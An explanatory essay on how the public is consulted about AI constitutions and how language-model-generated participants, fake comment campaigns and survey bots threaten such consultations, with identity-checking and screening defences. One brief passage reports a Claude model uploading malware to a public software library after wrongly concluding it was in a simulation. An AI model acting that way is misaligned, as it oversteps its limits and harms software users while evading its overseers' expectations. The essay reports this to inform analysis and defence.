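# Generated participants and simulated publics in setting values for AI

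## How the public is asked to set rules for AI

An AI constitution is a written set of rules or principles that a developer uses to train or govern an AI system. The best-known ones apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its rules as the Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released an 84-page constitution in January 2026, and Microsoft followed in September with a "humanist AI code of conduct", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). These documents include rules on what a chatbot may write about politics or sex, when it should refuse a request, and whether it should let a user switch it off.

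Company employees write and approve most of the text in AI constitutions. A public-input process is any procedure that asks members of the public what an AI constitution should say, and a few developers and researchers have tried one since 2023. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives part of the case for doing so. It argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgements about which people disagree, and that a more intelligent model does not resolve the disagreement. Someone has to make these judgements, and it is not obvious that it should be the staff of one company.

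Language models have made these processes harder to trust. Someone can easily use a model to write submissions that pass as citizens' own, and an organiser can use a model in place of the citizens. Following one process from start to finish shows where either problem would arise.

### From recruitment to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, ran a process called Collective Constitutional AI. In their paper of the same name, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe the resulting language model was the first trained on principles collected from the public.

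A survey company supplied about a thousand US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let the team match on race. The team also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, asking whether they had read news about it or talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without that screen had run into data problems. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, citing a March 2023 poll in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. The same poll suggests that the screen may have excluded a large minority of adults, who presumably differ from those who stayed.

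Those who passed went to Polis, an open-source platform that governments, journalists and academics use to map opinion in large groups. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements. They can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they do not reply to one another. The software compares voting records, places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386.

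The team wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, to show newcomers what a usable rule looked like. It also required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, hateful remarks and rules they thought a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That judgement was based on what a chatbot could do in 2023, and a team would have to reconsider it for a model that can send emails.

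The number of participants is unclear. Huang and colleagues report 1,002, but the two opinion groups add up to 1,094, and the stated average of 34 votes per person fits neither figure exactly (38,252 votes from 1,002 people would be about 38 each). There may be a simple explanation, such as people who voted but did not finish. Readers still need to know which number is right, because the authority of such a process comes largely from how many people took part.

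The team scored each of the 275 statements with a formula that rewards agreement across both opinion groups. It then went down the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude at the time. Matching that number kept the two documents comparable and lowered the risk that training would fail, but the cut-off had no democratic basis. Three people merged near-duplicates by hand, and the team reworded each result as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

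The odd phrasing comes from the training method, Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a model then picks the one that better fits a given principle. The developer uses many such picks to adjust the model's behaviour.

Anthropic trained two models this way that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and over half of its principles described behaviour to encourage rather than avoid. The two models scored almost identically on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test of stereotyping. It also reflected the opinions of every US political group less well,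 by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined more often to offer an opinion. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

These differences are modest, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. In 2026, models still don't always do so. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's in-house think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution every time, Harvard Gazette reported. One Claude model had uploaded malware to a public software library after wrongly concluding that it was working in a simulation. This matters when judging public-input processes, because they determine a model's written principles, which only partly govern its behaviour.

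*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different worry, that the process is a kind of majority rule in which principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. The scoring formula partly reduces this risk, since a statement that one opinion group dislikes scores badly. But there were only two groups, so the objections of a minority of a few percent, divided between them, would hardly change the score. The process also included no discussion in which such a minority could have argued its case.

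### How OpenAI consults the public on its Model Spec

OpenAI showed people examples and inferred rules from their choices, instead of asking them to write rules. In February 2025 it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that August it published a fuller exercise. *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking. They also scored criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

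To find out what the Model Spec implied for the same prompts, OpenAI then built a "Model Spec Ranker", a language model instructed to rank the four answers according to the written rules. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure is uncertain because many of the rules are vague enough to support several rankings. OpenAI also warns that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may reflect what the model had already learned about people's tastes. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

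OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the ranker's rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model judged whether the participants' written explanations supported each one. The researcher picked up points that the automated version missed, such as that participants would value a chatbot that detects indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the human version is slow and would not scale to a much larger crowd. OpenAI lists as a limitation that nobody asked the participants, in either case, whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

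In the final step, OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that a ranking of single answers cannot reveal, such as mass manipulation. The company also said that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that no user can override. OpenAI added the resulting changes to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* for that day mention clearer wording in the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking, along with several other improvements based on public input. Much of the update concerned other things, including new rules for AI agents.

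*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026, is a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so that others can inspect why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores built from those criteria also predicted human rankings outside the data used to build them. The criteria are useful for auditing, and the scores are a small step from asking people what they prefer towards predicting it. OpenAI's procedure for changing the rules remains internal. OpenAI said in March that any employee can propose an edit, staff from many departments approve the final version, and public feedback is one input among several. Its notes on the update of 18 August 2026 list changes on teenagers and on false premises, but no new public exercise.

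Anthropic showed its 2026 constitution to more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, observed that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution that flows from the governed. The company does survey the public, and on a far larger scale than in 2023. Anthropic (2026) reported answers from nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom feared job losses from AI. However, those results concern hopes and fears, and a fear of unemployment is harder to turn into a rule for a chatbot than a request for respectful answers.

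### Open calls, panels and mini-publics

Anthropic and OpenAI both used panels, recruiting people to fit set criteria. An open call accepts anyone who responds, as with OpenAI's online feedback forms and most government consultations. Open calls are cheap and attract people who care, but the respondents are not a representative sample of any population, and one person may respond many times.

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about a question, discuss it and decide. The organiser approaches the members, so a stranger cannot volunteer under many identities. Members also have time to change their minds, and they reach a considered judgement, whereas a panel mostly gives first reactions. Huang and colleagues thought that discussion among their participants could have produced more reflective public input, and OpenAI said its method needed more time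 for deliberation.

Recent proposals would give a mini-public real power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would select three constitutions from a pool rather than draft one, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

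Selection by lot does not keep fake participants out of every stage. In Frazier's scheme, members of the public could add a constitution to the pool by gathering 100,000 electronic signatures. It would be hard to fake the council itself but much easier to fake the signatures.

### Generated participants and simulated publics

A generated participant is a contribution that a language model made and that somebody presents as a real person's own. It deceives the organiser. A simulated public, also known as a silicon sample, is an openly declared set of model-generated respondents meant to stand for a population. The organiser chooses to use it and knows where the answers came from. (OpenAI's ranker is not a simulated public, because it stands for the written rules and not for any group of people.)

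One of the opening statements from 2023 was that the AI should "protect free speech and not engage in censorship". If a team put this rule to the public again today using the same procedure, a campaign group that wanted the rule could join the survey panel under several hundred names. Under each name, a model could answer the screening questions, cast 30 plausible votes to unlock the statement box, agree with the free-speech rule, and perhaps submit a rewording of it. The 30-vote requirement discouraged careless people in 2023 because it took time, but meeting it with a script takes almost no effort. If some of the fake participants voted like one opinion group on the other statements and some like the other group, the rule would appear to have support in both.

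The same thing can happen on a small scale without a campaign, when a genuine panel member who wants the fee lets a chatbot fill in the answers. Checking that person's identity would not reveal the problem.

The organiser would be the one to introduce a simulated public. In 2023 each participant voted on only about 35 of the 275 statements, so more than four-fifths of the possible votes were never cast. An organiser might use a model to fill the gaps, for example by estimating how a retired farmer in Ohio would vote on free speech, given his votes on other statements. An organiser could go further and skip recruitment, give the model a thousand such descriptions, or personas, and have a complete tally the same day. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, proposed a related but more careful idea in 2023. Neither approach is dishonest as long as the published result makes clear which votes came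 from a model.

To guard against generated participants, an organiser needs to check who is taking part and limit how much any one actor can add to the count. It has to remove fake votes even if they match what the average citizen thinks. An organiser that simulates a public already knows the answers are generated, so it has nothing to detect. It needs to establish whether the simulated vote on free speech is close to how real people would vote, including those with uncommon views, and whether a close match is enough when the purpose was to let people decide. The two cases overlap only when an organiser hides what it did. If a company passes off simulated answers as citizens' answers, those count as generated participants too, and the company deceives the people who read the result.

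## What generated submissions have done to consultations and surveys

To estimate how exposed a process is to generated submissions, an organiser has to distinguish four cases that look similar in an inbox. Some falsify the count, while others only change the wording.

| Case | Number of people | Opinions recorded | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents a person | False | False | False |
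| Somebody uses a real person's name without consent | False | False, and possibly the opposite of that person's view | False |
| A real person knowingly sends text that a model wrote | Correct | Correct | Not the sender's own |
| A real participant lets a model answer for them | Correct | False if the model chose the answers | Not the participant's own |

People signed letters that campaigns had written for them long before chatbots existed, and a person who reads a model's letter, agrees with it and sends it is in much the same position. The consultation's organiser should count that person, but loses a sign of how much the sender cares. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that lets a resident register an objection to housing projects once and have it sent automatically to every project under review. The objection is sincere,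 though the resident may never have heard of most of the projects.

A panel member who uses a model to fill in a questionnaire is harder to classify. If the model chose the answers, one real person took part but the tally contains an opinion that nobody holds. If the participant chose the answers and the model only wrote out the reasons, the tally is right. An organiser who sees only the finished questionnaire usually can't tell which happened.

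### Comment campaigns

In 2017, before language models could write a usable letter, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for the repeal, funded by broadband companies, accounted for about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student who opposed the repeal submitted about 7.7 million under invented names. Language models would have let the senders vary the wording, which makes fake comments harder to spot.

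The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones, using sales targets and a fee on each gas appliance. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

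Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, had hired CiviClick. Klink said the campaign had educated residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to give the board their views. He also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. If a company can guarantee the number of emails in advance, that number depends at least partly on the client's budget.

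CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. By his figure, about one in 25 of them sent a message. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club adviser who had supported the rules said he was highly sceptical of the denial.

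The agency's staff had their own reasons for suspicion. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weaker evidence than it seems, because a platform might also use one address to send letters for people who have agreed.

The staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails (Planning Magazine gives the number as roughly 175). Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

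Three out of five is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. If only 15% of all the named senders would have denied writing their emails, a random five would still include at least three deniers about one time in 40, and if 95% would have denied it, three or fewer deniers would be about as rare. For 20,000 emails, the interval runs from roughly 3,000 to 19,000 false ones.

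Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the five people who replied as a random sample, and 167 others did not answer. People who are angry to find their name on a letter they didn't send have more reason to reply than people who sent one, which would make 60% too high. Invented people can't reply at all, which would make it too low. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, the replies show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were false. The reprint's headline goes further than this evidence. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch, and it did not conclude that AI had generated the comments.

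The three denials matter more to the count than the argument about AI. If they are accurate, somebody used those people's names without consent, and the emails were false whether a model, a template or an employee produced the text. In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill that would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and clarify that "member of the public" does not include AI systems. As introduced, the bill would address invented people run by a model. It fits impersonation less well, since a person can impersonate someone without AI. An agency that applied it too broadly might also discard a letter from a resident who had used a chatbot for help with English.

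It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and the vote would have been tied if one member had switched sides. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by Klink's count. The day before the vote, a federal prosecutor threatened to sue, and some board members gave that threat as one reason for voting no, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. Orange County supervisors who sit on the board credited residents who came to speak. Their press release, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (Orange County Board of Supervisors, 2025), put the number of speakers against the rules at more than 250, but the Los Angeles Times counted about 250 speakers in total, on both sides.

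Similar reports have come from North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people listed as opponents of air-quality rules said they had never commented. That campaign used Speak4, another firm that advertises AI tools. The evidence in both places is that real names were used without consent, and Takemura notes that the messages may or may not have come from AI.

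### The 37,000 sign-ins in Washington State

In March 2026 the technology site Techdirt published *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort*. The effort was a bill to tax personal income above $1 million a year. The figure of 37,000 has a real source, but the words "fake", "AI" and "comments" all need correcting.

In its press release *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations*, Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax, counted 15,573 duplicate sign-ins for a Senate hearing and 22,251 for a House hearing, a total of 37,824. To sign in, a person enters a name on the legislature's website and marks "pro" or "con", so there was no argument for a model to write. The group accepted that some duplicates might be different people with common names, but argued that this could not explain names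 that appeared 50 or 100 times. The release did not mention AI.

Officials confirmed part of this. The Everett Post reported that the committee chair, April Berg, said an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates. She described the review as a quick text search for repeated names. Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026) quotes her as referring to potentially tens of thousands of "fraudulent or duplicate" entries, a phrase that does not specify how many were fraudulent. The clerk of the House told KUOW that his office was investigating (*Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular*, 2026).

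The evidence that people were impersonated is stronger than the evidence for the total number of false sign-ins. Invest in Washington Now listed more than 100 false sign-ins that it had confirmed, and Berg said nearly 200 people had contacted legislators. One was Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill and found herself signed in against it twice. A union official found that somebody had entered his name at 4:32 in the morning. GeekWire reported that many entries arrived within seconds of each other, even though the page had a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. The timing suggests a script, but a script can fill in names without a language model. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote more cautiously than Techdirt that the campaign "appears" to be the first driven by an AI-backed system, but repeated names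 and timestamps can't establish that.

The duplicates probably did not reverse the result. On the eve of the House hearing, KUOW counted over 100,000 names against the bill and fewer than 10,000 for it or marked "other". Even if all 22,251 House duplicates were fake opponents, nearly 78,000 opponents would remain. A Republican on the committee claimed over 100,000 unique opponents, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative*, a post on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk, removed names that appeared only at night and counted about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters. It also reported a suspicious overnight burst of 934 sign-ins in support. All these figures count unique names, and a search for duplicates would not catch an impersonator who used each stolen name only once.

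Even a list of only genuine sign-ins would not have shown what the state's residents thought of the tax. According to KUOW, sign-ins mostly show how well interest groups can mobilise their members. Supporters cited several polls with over 60% in favour of the tax, but voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in the past century. Legislators passed the tax anyway, and in July 2026 its opponents submitted more than 500,000 signatures for a ballot measure to repeal it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026).

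The bill's genuine opponents probably lost the most. Berg said the manipulation had called into question every sign-in on the bill, and some people had started adding remarks such as "definitely not a bot" beside their names. A consultation on AI rules would face the same problem. Once an organiser finds a few hundred stolen names on one side of a question, everyone on that side looks suspect, and someone on the other side could submit crude fakes to discredit them.

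### Paid survey panels

Anthropic and OpenAI recruited participants for their processes, so evidence about surveys is closer to their situation. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether a language model could pass as a survey respondent. He built a program that answered as a fictional person with a fixed age, education, income and party, and kept its answers consistent. He gave it 20 attention checks, questions that survey researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots, and repeated each with 300 different fictional people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

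Generating a completed survey cost about 5 cents, and a typical survey pays $1.50, so someone who collected the fee would keep about 97% of it. The most likely motive is money, so a process for setting AI rules can attract generated participants even if nobody cares how the rules turn out.

Westwood also showed that someone with a political motive could bias the program's answers with a single added instruction. Told to favour one party, the program kept reporting its fictional person's party membership but gave the favoured side's answers to almost every other political question. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls just before the 2024 US election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. The race was unusually close, but opinion on a proposed AI rule can be closely divided too. If 480 out of 1,000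 genuine participants support a free-speech rule, 41 fake supporters would give it a majority.

Generated responses can also distort a result when the model has been given no political instruction. In one replicated experiment, people said whether they would support a US military strike on a country described as either a democracy or a non-democracy. Among human participants in an earlier replication, support was about 9 percentage points higher for striking the non-democracy. Among the model's respondents, the difference was about 34 points, and when asked, the model usually guessed what the researchers expected to find. Public-input processes also reveal what their organisers expect. A model that picks up hints from opening statements, such as those in Collective Constitutional AI, could return the organisers' ideas with apparent public support.

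To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers in his experiment directly, without passing them through a survey website. He also did not enrol fictional people in a commercial panel and wait for invitations. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he therefore showed much less than his title implies. They distinguish people who use a model for help, programs that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and programs that stay enrolled in a panel under a lasting identity. They say that only the second had been demonstrated, and that the third is far harder because the panel company can monitor an account's history and devices.

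That distinction is useful to an organiser choosing between an open link and a managed panel. Their criticism that Westwood withheld his code is weaker, because in his manuscript he offers the code for generating and analysing the answers and withholds only the part that submits them automatically. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company.

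### How common it is

Showing that AI can generate responses does not establish how often it does, and the measurements so far disagree. The highest figure is for real participants who get help from AI. In 2024, 34.3% of a sample from Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, according to *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), as cited by Westwood. Because this figure counts people who admit to using AI, it does not measure the share of answers that a model wrote. It is also weak evidence about multiple-choice questions, where clicking an answer is easier than asking a chatbot.

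Estimates of how many surveys are completed entirely by a machine are much lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a preprint whose researchers collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human. They flagged about 16% of another 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots that the team ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. The team concluded that it had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots.

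Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and the participants had high approval ratings. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 chatbot surveys and all 124 human ones, but the trial was small. A tool that wrongly flagged 2% of humans would still make no mistakes on 124 human surveys about one time in 12, so false alarms could account for everything flagged at the 12 companies. The tool could also miss some fraud if real fraudsters use programs that are harder to recognise than the ones in the trial. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific has not released it.

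Westwood's estimate is higher. He told Mother Jones in January 2026 that at least 4% of responses in a recent experiment on a major survey platform were nonhuman. He thought surveys from organisations such as Pew Research Center, which recruits from randomly chosen home addresses, were probably still free of AI.

Human fraud may be a larger problem than bots for now. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research that found people trading survey accounts and sharing advice on getting paid for surveys they don't qualify for. Much of what looked like bot activity came from people abroad with little English. They could now use a chatbot to write fluent answers, which would make them harder to detect.

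### What this implies for a process on AI values

None of this evidence comes from a process for setting AI values, so it can't show whether generated participants have already joined one. An organiser's report of finding none doesn't settle the question either, unless it explains how the organiser checked, because a program that passes ordinary attention checks leaves nothing odd in the data. As a rough guide, figures from other surveys suggest that a panel of 1,000 might contain fewer than 10 machine-completed responses at the lower estimate and about 40 at Westwood's. If people submit them only for the fee, the 40 responses won't all favour the same rule, though they may share the model's biases. If one campaign controls all 40, it can use them to decide a close question.

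Written answers are more exposed to AI use than votes are. If OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants used AI as often as the 2024 sample reported, more than 300 of them might have had help explaining their rankings. The rankings could still be their own, but a researcher searching the explanations for an unusual reason would be reading some that a model had made more alike.

Open calls have no comparable baseline percentage of fakes, because the number depends on how much somebody wants to win. Washington's website, which used a CAPTCHA, collected more than 100,000 names for one hearing. The legislature learned that some were false mainly because senators and union leaders recognised their own names.

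## Checking that each participant is a real person

An organiser who counts votes on a rule for an AI system has to know that a person cast each vote and that nobody voted twice. Ruling out repeat votes is usually harder, because one real person can run a hundred accounts. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor takes part under many identities. An organiser can defend against this when recruiting people, checking who they are, screening their answers and contacting them afterwards.

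### Recruitment

The way people get into the process largely determines what it costs to enter many times.

| Recruitment | How a person gets in | What 100 entries require |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone can respond | 100 names and a script |
| Opt-in panel | People sign up with a survey company, which offers them paid surveys | 100 accounts that pass the company's checks, each of which earns a fee |
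| Probability panel | The organiser picks people at random from a list of nearly the whole population | Control of 100 of the addresses that the organiser happens to pick |
| Selection by lot for a mini-public | The organiser picks people at random and invites them to meetings | Control of 100 such addresses, and 100 people to attend |

Random selection is a defence because nobody can volunteer for it. If an organiser writes to one household in 10,000, somebody who controls 100 addresses has about a 1% chance of receiving an invitation. On an opt-in panel, people can sign up for as many surveys as they like and collect a small reward for each. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) says this has flooded such panels with "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys without trying to answer truthfully.

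In a 2023 study, Pew asked 16 yes/no questions, many about characteristics so rare that almost no honest person would answer "yes" to ten. On opt-in panels, 8% of respondents did, compared with 1% to 2% on probability panels. Such answers can produce false headlines. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong. When Pew surveyed its own randomly recruited panel, very few young people denied the Holocaust, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*.

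Random selection is slower and more expensive than an opt-in panel, and many invitees decline. It also excludes people who care about the question but were not invited. An organiser can partly make up for that by taking suggestions from anyone and letting only the random sample vote on them.

### Proof of identity

An organiser that wants an open vote has to check identities some other way. The most familiar check is to ask for a passport or driving licence, so that each extra entry requires another document. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a California legislative analysis of a bill on AI and public comment, cites a December 2024 FBI warning that generative AI makes counterfeit identity documents easier to produce.

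A live video call is harder to fake, but it can be done. The same analysis describes a Hong Kong fraud in which a company lost $25.6 million after a video meeting where everyone but the victim was a fake version of a real person. Few people would go to that trouble to influence a chatbot's rules today, though it is likely to get cheaper.

Participants can also vouch for one another. This requires no documents and suits a town or a professional association, where people know each other. But once a few fake accounts get in, they can vouch for more, so the organiser has to start with people it has met and limit how many newcomers each member can vouch for. This method also excludes people who know nobody in the process.

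Identity documents are worth stealing, so an organiser that stores them creates a security risk. Quinlan (2026), in *Over 42 million records exposed by local government technology platform*, reports that a security researcher found an exposed database tied to CitySourced, a civic engagement platform that local governments use. In a process on AI rules, a leak could connect people's names to their views on political or sexual content. The organiser can limit the damage by deleting each document after checking it, or by hiring a company to check the documents and report only whether each person passed.

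### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves digitally that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for such tools. Its 32 authors include people from OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, which have both run public-input processes.

It may seem impossible to stop somebody voting twice without knowing who they are. Cryptographers have several ways to do it, and one common design works like this:

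1. A participant, Ana, goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that she is a real person. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before.
2. Ana's phone picks a long random number, *k*, and keeps it secret. It sends the issuer a sealed version of *k*, from which nobody can work out the number. The issuer signs the sealed version digitally, and the phone converts the result into a valid signature on *k* itself.
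3. When Ana joins a consultation, her phone calculates a tag, *t* = *F*(*k*, *c*), where *c* is the consultation's name. The function *F* always gives the same tag for the same *k* and *c*, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to *k*.
4. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the phone holds a number signed by the issuer and calculated the tag from that number and this consultation's name.
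5. The organiser checks the proof and looks for the tag in its list of earlier votes. If the tag is new, the vote counts. If Ana tries again under another name, her credential can only produce the same tag, and the organiser rejects the vote.

The organiser learns that somebody with a valid credential has voted, but not that it was Ana. The issuer knows Ana has a credential, but it never saw *k*, so it could not pick out her tag even if the organiser handed over the whole list. Ana gets a different tag in the next consultation because it has a different name, so two organisers cannot compare lists to find out who took part in both.

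The proof is only as reliable as the issuer's check in step 1, because a forger who fools the issuer gets a genuine credential. If the organiser accepts credentials from three issuers, Ana can collect one from each and vote three times. If she loses her phone, the issuer has to cancel her old credential before replacing it, which is hard because the issuer never saw the secret number inside. Ana can also reveal her identity by describing her job and her street in a comment box.

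People can also rent out their credentials. Suppose they would do this for $20 each, and 480 of 1,000 participants support a rule. Someone could give the rule a majority by renting 41 more votes for $820. That price would deter someone who wants thousands of votes, but it is a weak deterrent when the result is close.

### Screening the answers

Most survey organisers look for suspicious answers instead of checking identities. The Pew Research Center tested three ways of spotting such answers on 11,114 respondents from an opt-in source, surveyed in November 2024.

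The first was a set of trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. Pew asked whether people used a made-up social network called Fizzypress, received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station or had served on a Polar-class icebreaker. One in ten claimed to have been to the space station. Pew also used Sentry, a commercial system that asks a few questions before the survey and checks the respondent's device and location. Finally, it asked for people's names and addresses and looked them up in a voter file, a national database of registered voters.

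| Method | Respondents removed | Remaining respondents who said "yes" at least 10 times out of 15 | Remaining written answers with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | None | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Sentry | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% |

Trap questions did about as well as Sentry while removing far fewer people. But part of their success is guaranteed, because anyone who says yes to everything will fail a trap question, so removing those who fail must reduce the number who say yes to everything.

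Pew's test of answer order is more independent. Before screening, 43% of respondents opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally when that option came first, and 34% when it came second. The order should hardly affect attentive people. Screening with trap questions cut the gap from 9 points to 4, while screening by voter-file matching widened it to 14.

Matching failed mainly because about half the respondents would not give their name and address. Those who refused were the better respondents, since only 3% of them said yes ten times or more, against 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. An organiser who treats willingness to give a name as a sign of honesty could therefore make the sample worse. The finding does not apply directly to a passport check, which requires more than a plausible name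 and address, but it suggests that many genuine people would object to one.

Screening can also move a result further from the truth. Before screening, Pew's respondents split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, which Trump had won by about 2 points. Harris led by 3 points after screening with trap questions, 6 with Sentry and 7 with the voter file. According to Pew, the genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, and bogus respondents had hidden the imbalance because they tended to name the winner. If screening changes which AI rule wins, the organiser should publish the results with and without screening.

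Pew's respondents were mostly careless or dishonest people, and perhaps simple bots. Pew classed only 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated and warned that it could have missed subtler ones. Westwood's program, which passed nearly every attention check, would probably not claim to have been to the space station. Trap questions are still worth including because they are easy to add, but passing them is poor evidence that a respondent is human.

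### Why detectors flag so many real people

Suppose an organiser receives 10,000 submissions, of which a language model generated 500. The organiser uses a detector that catches 90% of generated submissions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It flags 450 generated submissions and 475 of the 9,500 human ones, so 51% of the 925 flagged submissions came from humans.

When fakes are rarer, real people make up a larger share of those flagged. If 100 of the 10,000 submissions were generated, the same detector would flag 90 of those and 495 genuine ones, so 85% of the flagged submissions would come from real people.

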